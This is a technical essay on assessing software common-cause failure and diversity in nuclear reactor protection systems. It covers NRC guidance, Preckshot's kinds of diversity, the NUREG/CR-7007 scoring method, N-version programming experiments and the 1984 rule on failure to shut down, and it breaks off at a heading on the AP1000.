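For any spurious operation that the applicant has not fully mitigated or eliminated from consideration, the consequences must stay within the limits in the plant's safety analysis report or its license amendment request. Reviewers look first at equipment that is not safety-related but is connected to safety equipment, because safety-related equipment already has to meet separate requirements for quality and independence. They then look at systems that can affect the nuclear reaction.

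Partial failures need separate analysis because they can mislead operators. Mitsubishi examined four conditions: partial actuation, conflicting commands, erroneous signals, and a failure to act while the displays indicate success. Conflicting commands arise when the failed computers command a valve to close and the backup commands it to open. Designers resolve these conflicts with priority logic, and the NRC staff want protective actions to take precedence.

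### An illustrative case: loss of feedwater

The following example uses round numbers for an imaginary pressurized-water reactor and a simple heat balance in place of the computer simulation that a real assessment would need.

The reactor produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. Its coolant carries the heat to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The steam generators hold 200 tonnes of this water, and each kilogram absorbs 1.5 megajoules as it boils. At full power they boil off 2 tonnes per second, which the feedwater pumps normally replace.

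All the feedwater pumps stop at time zero. The protection system should trip the reactor at 30 seconds, when 140 tonnes of water remain, and then start the auxiliary feedwater pumps. A hidden defect in all four divisions prevents both actions.

The diverse actuation system has a lower setpoint than the main system, so that the main system can act first. It responds after 50 seconds, when 100 tonnes remain, then waits 10 seconds to confirm the signal. The reactor trips at 60 seconds, with 80 tonnes left.

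Decay heat then averages roughly 3% of full power, or 90 megawatts, over the next 20 minutes, which boils off 60 kilograms of water per second. The 80 tonnes would last about 22 minutes. If the diverse system also starts auxiliary pumps that deliver 70 kilograms per second after two minutes, the amount of water stops falling at about 76 tonnes and slowly recovers.

| Case | Reactor trip | Water left at trip | Auxiliary feedwater | Result |
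|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system works | 30 seconds | 140 tonnes | Automatic | Level recovers |
| CCF; diverse system trips the reactor and starts feedwater | 60 seconds | 80 tonnes | Automatic, at 2 minutes | Level recovers from about 76 tonnes |
| CCF; diverse system only trips the reactor | 60 seconds | 80 tonnes | Operators must start it | Dry after about 23 minutes if they do not |
| CCF; no diverse system or operator action | None | Not applicable | None | Dry after 100 seconds |

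Loss of feedwater is an anticipated operational occurrence, so the 10% dose limit applies and the coolant boundary must stay intact. In the second case, the steam generators never run out of water and keep removing heat, so the plant should meet both limits. A real assessment would confirm this by calculating the peak coolant pressure.

The third case depends on how fast operators act. In their design-basis analysis, KEPCO and KHNP assumed that operators would take no action for the first 30 minutes. Under the same assumption, the steam generators would run dry in this case. An applicant would have to justify relying on a faster response or design the backup to start the pumps automatically.

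In the last case, the steam generators dry out in less than two minutes while the reactor is still producing heat. If the reactor coolant weighs 250 tonnes, full power would at first heat it by about 2°C per second. The rising temperature would reduce the reactor's power, but the coolant would also expand, and its rising pressure would threaten the boundary that the criteria protect. This design therefore needs a diverse trip.

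A large pipe break usually leaves less time to respond than a loss of feedwater, because the reactor quickly loses its coolant. KEPCO and KHNP calculated the reactor vessel's water level and the fuel cladding temperature with and without an automatic safety injection signal. In December 2009, Mitsubishi removed leak detection from its analysis and added a description of its model for a large break. In May 2011, it added automatic emergency core cooling to the diverse system and removed starting safety injection from the list of manual actions.

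### Where the method can go wrong

The result depends on where the analyst draws the blocks. If the blocks are too small, the analyst may assume that a fault stays inside one block when it would spread to others. If they are too large, one assumed failure disables equipment that would have survived, and the applicant may pay for an unnecessary backup. Preckshot acknowledges that the boundary may depend on promises the applicant makes about connections it has not yet designed.

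Preckshot's blocks always include hardware, because a software error can make the whole machine fail. BTP 7-19 also allows a block to be a subroutine, such as a voting routine that several functions use, which helps in tracing shared code. If the trip computers and the emergency cooling computers run the same voting routine, a diagram of machines alone could show two different blocks without showing the code they share.

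Judging whether blocks are identical is equally uncertain. Preckshot's standard is a significant difference in parameters, timing and logic, with no numerical threshold. In his sample analyses, he assumes without testing that different inputs and different programs make a shared failure unlikely. He also excludes the common operating system as a separate cause of failure because he considers it very simple, but notes that this reasoning would not hold for a complex operating system that runs several tasks at once.

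Hidden dependencies are the most serious problem, because an analyst can trace only the connections that appear in the design documents. When NRC reviewers consider a failure, they may assume that the diverse blocks work as designed. In the feedwater case, that assumption would be wrong if the diverse system received its water-level reading through one of the failed computers. The reading might stay normal while the steam generators boiled dry, and the diverse system would not act.

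Blocks that run different programs may still share a network, a power supply, a maintenance tool or a mistaken requirement. BTP 7-19 therefore tells reviewers to look for shared resources and tools. It also lists unidentified dependencies and unexpected interactions as sources of vulnerability, though no checklist can cover all of them.

The method also ignores how likely the failure is. EPRI's *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004), from the US power industry's research institute, calls it "overly restrictive" to assume that a software common-cause failure is certain to happen. It argues that plant owners and the NRC sometimes spent heavily on backups for events that contributed little to a plant's risk.

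Preckshot intended the assumption only as a way to find weak points, and wanted engineers to decide afterwards whether to correct them. The 2023 policy leaves more room for that decision than the 1993 policy did, but applicants still need an accurate account of what each failure would disable.

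## The kinds of diversity regulators accept

Preckshot compares two blocks on six kinds of diversity to decide whether they count as identical. Each kind removes only some shared causes of failure.

| Kind | What differs | Reactor example | A shared cause it removes | A shared cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The technical approach to the same problem | An analog backup for a computer-based trip system | A software defect | A wrong setpoint specified for both |
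| Equipment | The hardware | Different computer platforms for protection and normal control, as in the AP1000 | A fault in one platform's chips or circuit boards | An error in a specification that both follow |
| Functional | The physical function or its mechanism | Boron injection as well as control rods | Jammed rods | A failed computer that should start both |
| Signal | The measurement that prompts the action | Tripping on either high pressure or high neutron flux | A misleading reading of one of them | An error in a voting routine that handles both |
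| Human | The people who design, install or maintain the system | Different technicians calibrating different divisions | One technician's repeated mistake | An error in the procedure they all follow |
| Software | The program | Two separately written programs that decide when to trip | A coding mistake in one program | An error in the requirements for both |

Signal diversity can help when a boiling-water reactor's main steam valves close accidentally. The rising pressure collapses steam bubbles in the core, and because water slows neutrons better than steam does, the reactor's power rises too. If engineers specified the wrong pressure limit, the neutron flux trip may still work, but two brands of computer that apply the same wrong limit will both fail.

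The six kinds overlap, and Preckshot separates them only for convenience. For example, a processor with a different architecture requires a different compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so equipment diversity brings some software diversity. Preckshot also warns that diversity cannot replace independence, and his method assumes that two different systems fail together if they depend on each other.

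### Which differences count most

Within each kind, Preckshot lists the possible differences in order of effect. These are the two ends of each list:

| Kind | Strongest difference | Weakest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | Different versions of one design |
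| Functional | Different physical mechanisms | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | Different programming languages |

A different brand name adds little diversity by itself, so fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above the same design from two manufacturers. Among software differences, programming language ranks last because modern languages offer similar features, so changing the language has little effect on a program's algorithms or timing. Preckshot ranks different companies first under human diversity because management controls the resources engineers have and the culture they work in.

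Signal diversity falls between the two extremes when sensors detect different quantities through the same physical effect. Pressure and water level may both come from differential-pressure sensors, so a weakness in that type of sensor could affect both.

Preckshot's rules for combining the six kinds of diversity imply a rough order, though he does not rank them because their importance depends on the situation. An analog system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers also need some software diversity, or some functional and signal diversity, to count as diverse. If one developer builds both on similar equipment, they probably need software diversity together with functional or signal diversity. Design diversity is therefore the strongest kind, while equipment and human diversity are not enough even together. Preckshot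 considers human diversity the hardest to assess.

The order changes if the mistake lies in the requirements. Wood, Belles and colleagues (2010) found in the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* that only functional and signal diversity could help with flawed requirements, because only these change what a system is meant to detect or do. An analog circuit built to a wrong specification has the same error as a computer built to it. If Wyman and Johnson were right that errors in requirements cause more trouble than coding errors, functional and signal diversity deserve more weight than Preckshot's rules suggest.

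The terms also vary between organizations. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards, gives tripping on both pressure and temperature as an example of functional diversity. Preckshot would call that signal diversity.

### Three families of strategy

Preckshot's method shows where a plant needs diversity but not how much is enough. When plant owners applied it to digital upgrades, they typically concluded that human diversity was the only kind they could be fairly confident the NRC would accept. The agency therefore commissioned NUREG/CR-7007, a study by Wood and colleagues. They collected examples from the aerospace, aviation, chemical and rail industries and from nine nuclear plants outside the United States, then grouped the acceptable combinations of diversity into three families by technology.

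Strategy A uses fundamentally different technologies. The main example is Sizewell B in Britain, where the primary protection system uses microprocessors and the secondary one uses magnetic logic elements.

Strategy B uses different approaches within one technology, such as microprocessors and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are both digital. A microprocessor carries out a program's instructions in sequence. An FPGA is a chip whose logic gates engineers connect to form a circuit for a particular task, and the parts of that circuit can work in parallel. The designers of Olkiluoto 3 in Finland chose microprocessors for the main safety system and FPGAs for its backup.

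Strategy C uses different architectures within the same approach, such as two microprocessors of different design. Wood and colleagues found examples in several plants' backup systems and in aircraft flight controls.

The more alike the technologies are, the more differences designers must add deliberately. The basic version of Strategy A requires seven such differences, Strategy B nine and Strategy C twelve. An analog circuit automatically differs from a computer in its logic, timing and hardware. Designers who use two microprocessors must choose different processor architectures, circuit boards, algorithms, operating environments and programming languages. All three strategies also require different functions and signals, as far as the plant's physics and available measurements allow.

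An applicant can use one of these combinations, a listed variant, or a different combination with an explanation of why it gives comparable protection.

### How the scoring works

Wood and colleagues also built a worksheet that gives a design a numerical score for diversity. It splits equipment diversity into two attributes, one for the manufacturer and one for the hardware that processes the logic. It also replaces human diversity with "life-cycle" diversity and software diversity with "logic" diversity. The worksheet has seven attributes, with 25 criteria in total.

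Each criterion's weight follows Preckshot's order. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for an attribute with four criteria, and 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167 for an attribute with three.

Each attribute also has a weight, based on how often 15 existing strategies used its criteria. Signal diversity has three criteria, so the 15 strategies could have used them 45 times in all. They used them 39 times, so the weight is 39/45, or 0.867.

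The score is then:

Score = 100 × the sum, over all attributes, of (attribute weight × total weight of the criteria the design meets)

The normalized score is the raw score divided by 271, the average for the 15 strategies. Wood and colleagues propose 1.0 as the threshold for sufficient diversity.

In the worked example, a pressurized-water reactor has a microprocessor-based protection system. The owner finds that a common-cause failure during a large pipe break might push the plant past its safety limits. The system already uses different measurements and protective actions, but its score is well below the threshold. The owner therefore adds another manufacturer's analog backup, which detects the loss of coolant by measuring the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure.

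| Attribute | Weight | Points for the existing system | Points for the analog backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 | 0 | 67 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0.250 | 0 | 10 |
| Logic-processing equipment | 0.644 | 0 | 45 |
| Function | 0.600 | 50 | 60 |
| Life cycle | 0.683 | 0 | 48 |
| Signal | 0.867 | 72 | 43 |
| Logic | 0.733 | 29 | 73 |
| Total, before rounding | | 152 | 346 |
| Normalized score | | 0.56 | 1.28 |

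When a user selects a different technology, the worksheet automatically adds points for differences in hardware, logic and development teams, unless the user removes the credit. Assumed differences like these supply about 193 of the backup's 346 points. Without them, the backup would score 0.57, almost the same as the system it protects.

### How far to trust the score

The attribute weights are based on the assumption that when engineers use a kind of diversity often, they do so because it works. They may also use it because it is cheap, familiar or already present in the plant. The threshold is an average, so some of the strategies used to set it must fall below it.

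Manufacturer diversity has a low weight partly because the formula divides by four, as if one design could meet all four of its criteria. The criteria are close to being alternatives, since two systems come either from one manufacturer or from two. Dividing by one, as Wood and colleagues do for design diversity, would raise the weight from 0.25 to 1.0.

The document also gives the normalizing constant inconsistently, as 259, 271 and 286 in different places, and for three of the criteria it counts 16 uses among only 15 strategies. The choice of constant does not affect the worked example, but it could change the result in a closer case.

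An analog backup that reads the same signals as the main system and applies the same trip limits would score about 273 with the credits that Wood and colleagues treat as inherent in Strategy A. That is just above the threshold if the constant is 271 and below it if the constant is 286. The backup would still share every error in the limits. The guidance partly protects against this by telling users to match the kinds of diversity to the failures they have postulated, but the score does not depend on whether they have done so.

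In BTP 7-19, the NRC staff warn that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only basis for justifying a design's diversity. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that no one can yet quantify the effect of diversity. They checked their threshold against two backup designs, one of a type the NRC had approved and one proposed for licensing. Both scored above 1.0. This shows that the method broadly agrees with regulators' judgment, but not that a higher score means fewer common-cause failures.

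A later method uses letter grades to estimate the beta factor, the fraction of failures that are shared. In the case study in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), analysts graded a reactor trip system on eight factors, including separation, testing, safety culture, and a single factor that combined redundancy and diversity. The resulting beta was 0.429 for software and 0.045 for hardware, and the combined factor accounted for 56% of the points behind the software figure. Engineers can use the beta in a risk model, but the grades still depend on judgment.

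### Cases of partial diversity

A plant owner may want to buy both the protection system and its backup from one vendor with two product lines. Preckshot's ranking gives this arrangement substantial credit if the designs are fundamentally different, but he notes that separate management teams within a company sometimes share engineers. Wood and colleagues accept a single manufacturer if it sets up separate teams for management, design and testing.

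Buying from two vendors may not provide diversity, because many computers contain the same chips. In the most extreme case, two suppliers sell identical circuit boards, bought from a third company, under their own labels. An assessor therefore has to check the parts inside the equipment as well as who sold it.

Wood and colleagues used two designs to check their threshold, one of which was a backup of this kind. It protects a generic Westinghouse plant against an anticipated transient without scram, a disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. The backup comes from the same manufacturer as the main system and uses a different version of the same equipment design. It still scored 291, or 1.07, mostly because its functions, signals and logic differ from the main system's. About 20 of those points are for a separate management team. Without them, the same equipment would score 270, just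 below the threshold.

An FPGA, a type of programmable logic chip, normally differs from a microprocessor in how it represents and carries out a function, but engineers can also configure it to imitate a microprocessor and run the same software. In that case, Wood and colleagues withdraw the credit for different processing and treat the pair as a candidate for Strategy C, which requires more deliberate differences.

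Even an ordinary FPGA design can contain errors like those in software, because engineers describe its circuit in a specialized programming language and use software tools to turn the description into a chip configuration. Under BTP 7-19, the resulting logic counts as software, so replacing a microprocessor with an FPGA does not by itself exempt a system from the rules on software common-cause failure.

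Shared tools and code can also make systems less diverse than they appear. Different processors usually need different compilers, but engineers can often compile the same source code for both, and any defect in that code then ends up in both systems. A shared operating system or math library likewise puts identical code in both. None of the worksheet's 25 criteria mentions compilers or libraries, so two programs could earn full credit for different algorithms while relying on the same library.

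Some design differences provide almost no useful diversity in software. Designers of relay circuits used to claim diversity between circuits that trip when they lose power and those that trip when they receive it. According to Preckshot, experience showed that this was less effective than they had supposed, even for relays. In a program, a single instruction that reverses a signal creates the same difference.

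Diversity is hardest to judge when two teams have the same training. The worksheet gives about 14 points for different designers, even if they learned the same methods or previously worked together. Hiring an outside company with a different background may reduce shared habits, but Preckshot warns that a company with little experience of nuclear protection systems may make fundamental errors. He also cites sparse evidence that programmers working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes.

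## Whether separately written programs fail independently

The value of a second program depends on how often programmers make the same mistakes. If two programs each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only 1 demand in a million. If they tend to fail on the same demands, the second program may add very little.

Researchers have studied the question mainly through N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, without communicating. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output as correct. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and engineers had proposed similar arrangements for reactor shutdown. Some advocates expected voting to make up for cheaper, less thoroughly tested versions.

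Those hopes depended on statistical independence, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee independence.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all in Pascal. The specification, originally from an aerospace company, described part of an anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and determined whether to launch an interceptor.

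Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program, so that this screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

All 27 programs then ran on the same one million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results, and the researchers counted a failure if any differed from the results of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million inputs represented about 20 years of service, since each input stood for an unusual event and a real system might meet one such event every ten minutes.

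Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some coincident failures would happen by chance even if the programs failed independently. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, puts the expected number at 127, about a tenth of the number observed. The test statistic, which measures this gap in standard deviations, was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

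Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and roughly half involved two or more programs. Some of the others were ordinary slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a function call, and that program failed 1,297 times.

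The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

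The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same errors. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch the random slips, leaving mainly the misconceptions that people share. The researchers did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already used and corrected.

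Different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input. In a later reply to critics, the researchers reported that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

### The objections

Avizienis and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They called the programs casual classroom work, the tests inadequate and the problem too small. They also pointed to their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where identical faults were rare.

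In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, much lower than in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. The 200 tests were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own programs. The UCLA program was longer, at 1,288 lines compared with an average of 554 for Knight and Leveson's programs, but both were tiny by industrial standards.

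They also argued that the UCLA researchers were wrong to count faults, because a voter compares outputs. As far as they could find, the UCLA team had never tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The critics' main claim was that a more disciplined process would remove the shared faults. The best check on this is a NASA-led experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one used at UCLA. One of the critics, Kelly, took part. The results also led Eckhardt and colleagues to reject independence (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

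The reply gives average failure rates for single programs and for groups of three that vote:

| Experiment | Programs | Inputs | One program | Three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | About 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| Kelly, at UCLA | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |

Kelly's inputs were not random and may have been chosen to be difficult, so the last row cannot be fairly compared with the others. Voting helped in all three experiments, but by very different amounts.

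Some of the objections are valid. All the programmers were students, although the one with the most real-time experience also made mistakes that others shared. The programs were small, so the experiment could not show how faults behave in the connections between parts of a large system. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence did not hold for this problem, and that predictions based on that assumption could be too optimistic. They did not claim that their result held for other problems, or that N-version programming never works.

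### The Eckhardt and Lee model

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), why using separate teams does not ensure that programs fail independently. They considered all the programs that different people might write to one specification. For any demand x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. An easy demand has a θ near zero, and a demand on which one program in ten fails has a θ of 0.1.

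A randomly chosen program fails on a random demand with probability p, the average of θ over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. Two separately chosen programs each fail on a particular demand x with probability θ(x), regardless of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging θ(x)² over all demands with the same weights gives the probability that both fail on a random demand.

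The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

If two separately written programs each had an average probability p of failing on a demand and failed independently, both would fail together with probability p². On average, the probability of joint failure exceeds p² by the variance in difficulty across demands, so the pair does worse than independence predicts unless every demand is equally difficult.

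Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result intuitively. If one program fails on an unknown demand, the demand is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the two teams work in perfect isolation.

Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that a program fails on a hard demand 1% of the time, and that no program fails on the rest. One program then fails on 1% of 1% of demands, or 1 in 10,000. Both programs in a pair fail on 1% × 1% × 1%, or 1 in a million. If their failures were independent, the rate would be 1 in 100 million. The true rate is a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the variance in difficulty between demands.

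The same average failure rate can produce very different results for a pair, depending on how concentrated the difficulty is:

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard demand | One program fails | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | Equal |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 times higher |
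| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times higher |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times higher |

In this example, the second column also gives the probability that the second program fails given that the first has failed. This probability plays much the same role as beta, the fraction of failures that are shared in the beta-factor model.

The bottom row describes a mistake in the specification, which every program written from it shares.

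The published counts from the 1986 experiment allow the same calculation for real programs. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, a pair would have failed together on about 0.4. The second program failed on about 2% of the inputs where the first failed, so the pair failed about 54 times less often than a single program, but still about 36 times as often as it would have with independent failures.

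Eckhardt and Lee also showed how much assuming independence can underestimate the number of voting programs needed. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails on 2 demands in 10,000, and no demand causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Five voting programs would bring the failure probability below 1 in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 are needed when coincident failures are included.

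Adding programs to a majority vote can make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on a particular demand, a larger group of programs is more likely to have a wrong majority, so voting is more likely to fail on that demand than a single program is. This does not apply to a diverse backup that can trip the reactor by itself, because the trip is lost only if both systems fail.

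### Different methods and the Littlewood and Miller model

Eckhardt and Lee assumed all programs come from the same population, as if one company hired two teams and let them work as they liked. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller asked what happens if the teams must use different methods, such as different languages, algorithms or testing regimes. Engineers call this forced diversity.

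Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The probability that both programs fail on a demand is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over all demands gives:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the same demands tend to be difficult for both methods. It is positive if they do, zero if there is no relation, and negative if demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. When the methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance in the Eckhardt and Lee formula.

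To continue the example, suppose that each method has its own hard 1% of demands and fails on them 1% of the time:

| Overlap between the two sets of hard demands | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 in 1 million | 100 times higher |
| Half | 1 in 2 million | 50 times higher |
| Only by chance (1% of each set) | 1 in 100 million | Equal |
| None | Never | Lower |

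Even if two programs share only half of their hard demands, they still fail together 50 times as often as independence predicts. Most of the benefit comes only when they share very few hard demands.

If an assessor could show that the covariance was negative, multiplying the two failure rates would give a safe estimate of the joint failure rate. Littlewood and Miller calculated a negative correlation from one experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the correlation for the 1986 programs was positive. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and know of no current way to justify claiming it for a real system.

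How often each program fails also matters, not only how different the programs are. Suppose that programs written by method B fail on 2% of the demands that are hard for method A. Replacing one of two A programs with a B program would then double the pair's failure rate, from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, even if A avoided all of B's other failures. A manager who chooses an unfamiliar method or supplier for the sake of diversity takes this risk. Preckshot's warning about companies with little nuclear experience concerns the same trade-off.

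Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to functional diversity, which in their usage includes what Preckshot calls signal diversity. Different sensors make physical failures less likely to coincide, but do not make design faults in the processing independent. For instance, an unusually fast accident might be difficult for both the programmers of a pressure trip and those of a neutron flux trip. Different signals are still the main protection against a wrong limit in the specification, but how much they help against other errors has to be shown.

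### Later evidence on pairs of programs

Later studies used far more programs. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used more than 2.5 million programs written for over 1,500 problems on Online Judge, a programming competition website that marks entries automatically. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used 36,123 programs written for a single problem, enough to compare the theories of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller with what programmers actually did.

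Researchers can use collections of this size to study θ directly. An ordinary project cannot do this because it does not produce thousands of versions of a reactor trip program. However, contest problems differ greatly from protection software in size, testing and the consequences of an error, so these collections are better for testing the theory than for supplying a failure rate to use in a safety case.

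van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) had earlier concluded that independence could not be assumed, because separate teams can still make similar mistakes. They nevertheless thought the case for diversity remained strong, since the possible gain seemed larger than the gain from trying to write one very reliable program. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* used another large population of programs to test rules that require specific differences between two components, and described the effectiveness of such rules as an open question.

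There is less evidence from professional programmers. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and others in which industrial programmers built a main program and a backup to commercial standards. The backup masked about 70% of the failures the main program would have had alone. This suggests the overlap in failures is not just a result of using students, though one pair of programs cannot establish a typical figure.

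In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs. They also found more coincident failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently, although voting still helped.

Even copies of a single program do not always fail together, because some software faults appear only when a computer's memory or operating system is in a particular state. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem's fault-tolerant machines in which two loosely synchronized copies of the same software tolerated 82% of software failures. Reactor protection divisions have less of this accidental protection against errors in the trip logic, because they all process nearly the same readings at once.

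### How much credit a second program deserves

In the experiments, adding a second or third program usually reduced failures, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Individual systems also differed greatly from the averages. In the 1986 data, some groups of three voting programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, but many other pairs never failed together.

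An assessor usually has one particular pair and cannot know which kind it is. If tests show that each program fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the assessor can conclude from this only that the two fail together on no more than 1 in 1,000, because they cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. Claiming a lower rate requires evidence about the pair itself.

Testing can supply some of that evidence, but only for modest claims. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 realistic test demands without a failure. For 1 in 10,000 they need about 46,000, and Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers completed a test of that size for the primary protection system at Sizewell B. For 1 in a million, the rate at which two 1-in-1,000 programs would fail together if their failures were independent, engineers would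 need about 4.6 million.

Comparing two programs' outputs misses the cases in which both are wrong in the same way, so it cannot replace knowing the right answers. More testing of each program may not help much with shared faults either. In one UCLA experiment, 2 of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical to each other, as were 2 of the 5 that later tests found. Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made programs fail together. These studies are small, but if they are right, shared failures could make up a larger fraction of the remaining failures as software improves.

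This evidence matters for the NRC's method, in which reviewers may assume that diverse blocks work as designed. For two programs written from the same specification, that is close to assuming they have no shared faults. This assumption is easier to defend when the backup uses different signals, a separately derived specification and simpler technology, because the two designs then share fewer difficulties.

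## Backup actuation systems and manual controls

Many plants have a diverse actuation system, a small, simpler and separate automatic system that trips the reactor or starts cooling equipment if the main protection system fails. Operators can also serve as the backup if they have enough time and suitable controls. American plants had similar equipment before digital protection systems became common because an NRC rule about reactors that fail to shut down required it.

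### The 1984 rule on failure to shut down

On February 25, 1983, low water level in a steam generator at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey produced an automatic trip signal. The sensors and logic worked, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators then found that the same breakers had failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed, because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

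The automatic signal was supposed to open each breaker by cutting the voltage to a small device inside it, but the device stuck. The operators succeeded because their manual switch also energized a different device in each breaker, the shunt trip coil, which still worked.

In 1984 the NRC issued 10 CFR 50.62, which requires plants to have other ways of coping when a disturbance occurs and the control rods do not enter the core:

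| Reactor | Equipment the rule requires |
|---|---|
| All pressurized-water reactors | Automatic start of auxiliary feedwater and automatic turbine trip |
| Pressurized-water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | Also a second automatic system that trips the reactor |
| Boiling-water reactors | A second system for inserting the rods, boron injection, and automatic shutoff of the recirculation pumps |

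The feedwater and turbine equipment must be diverse from the reactor trip system "from sensor output to final actuation device", according to the NRC's summary of the rule in an AP1000 safety evaluation. The two systems may therefore share sensors.

The rule does not require Westinghouse's pressurized-water reactors to have a second way of inserting the rods. Instead, the turbine trip reduces the flow of steam, so the water in the steam generators lasts longer. As the reactor coolant heats up, it becomes less dense and slows neutrons less effectively, so the reactor's power falls. Auxiliary feedwater then removes the remaining heat.

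In BTP 7-19, the NRC staff let an owner who installs a digital protection system count this existing equipment in the D3 assessment as a diverse means of shutting down the reactor, under three conditions. The equipment must not be vulnerable to the same common-cause failure as the new trip system, must be good enough to work in the conditions of the event, and must respond to the accident in question.

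Equipment that meets the 1984 rule may not be an adequate backup for a digital protection system. Equipment that differed from an old analog trip system may run on the same computer platform as the trip system's digital replacement, so one defect could disable both. The rule also requires the feedwater equipment to be diverse only from the reactor trip system, but a digital upgrade may combine reactor trip and emergency cooling functions in one system. Equipment designed to respond to a loss of feedwater may not respond to a pipe break, and equipment that only starts feedwater and trips the turbine cannot substitute for a reactor trip.

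### The AP1000's diverse actuation system

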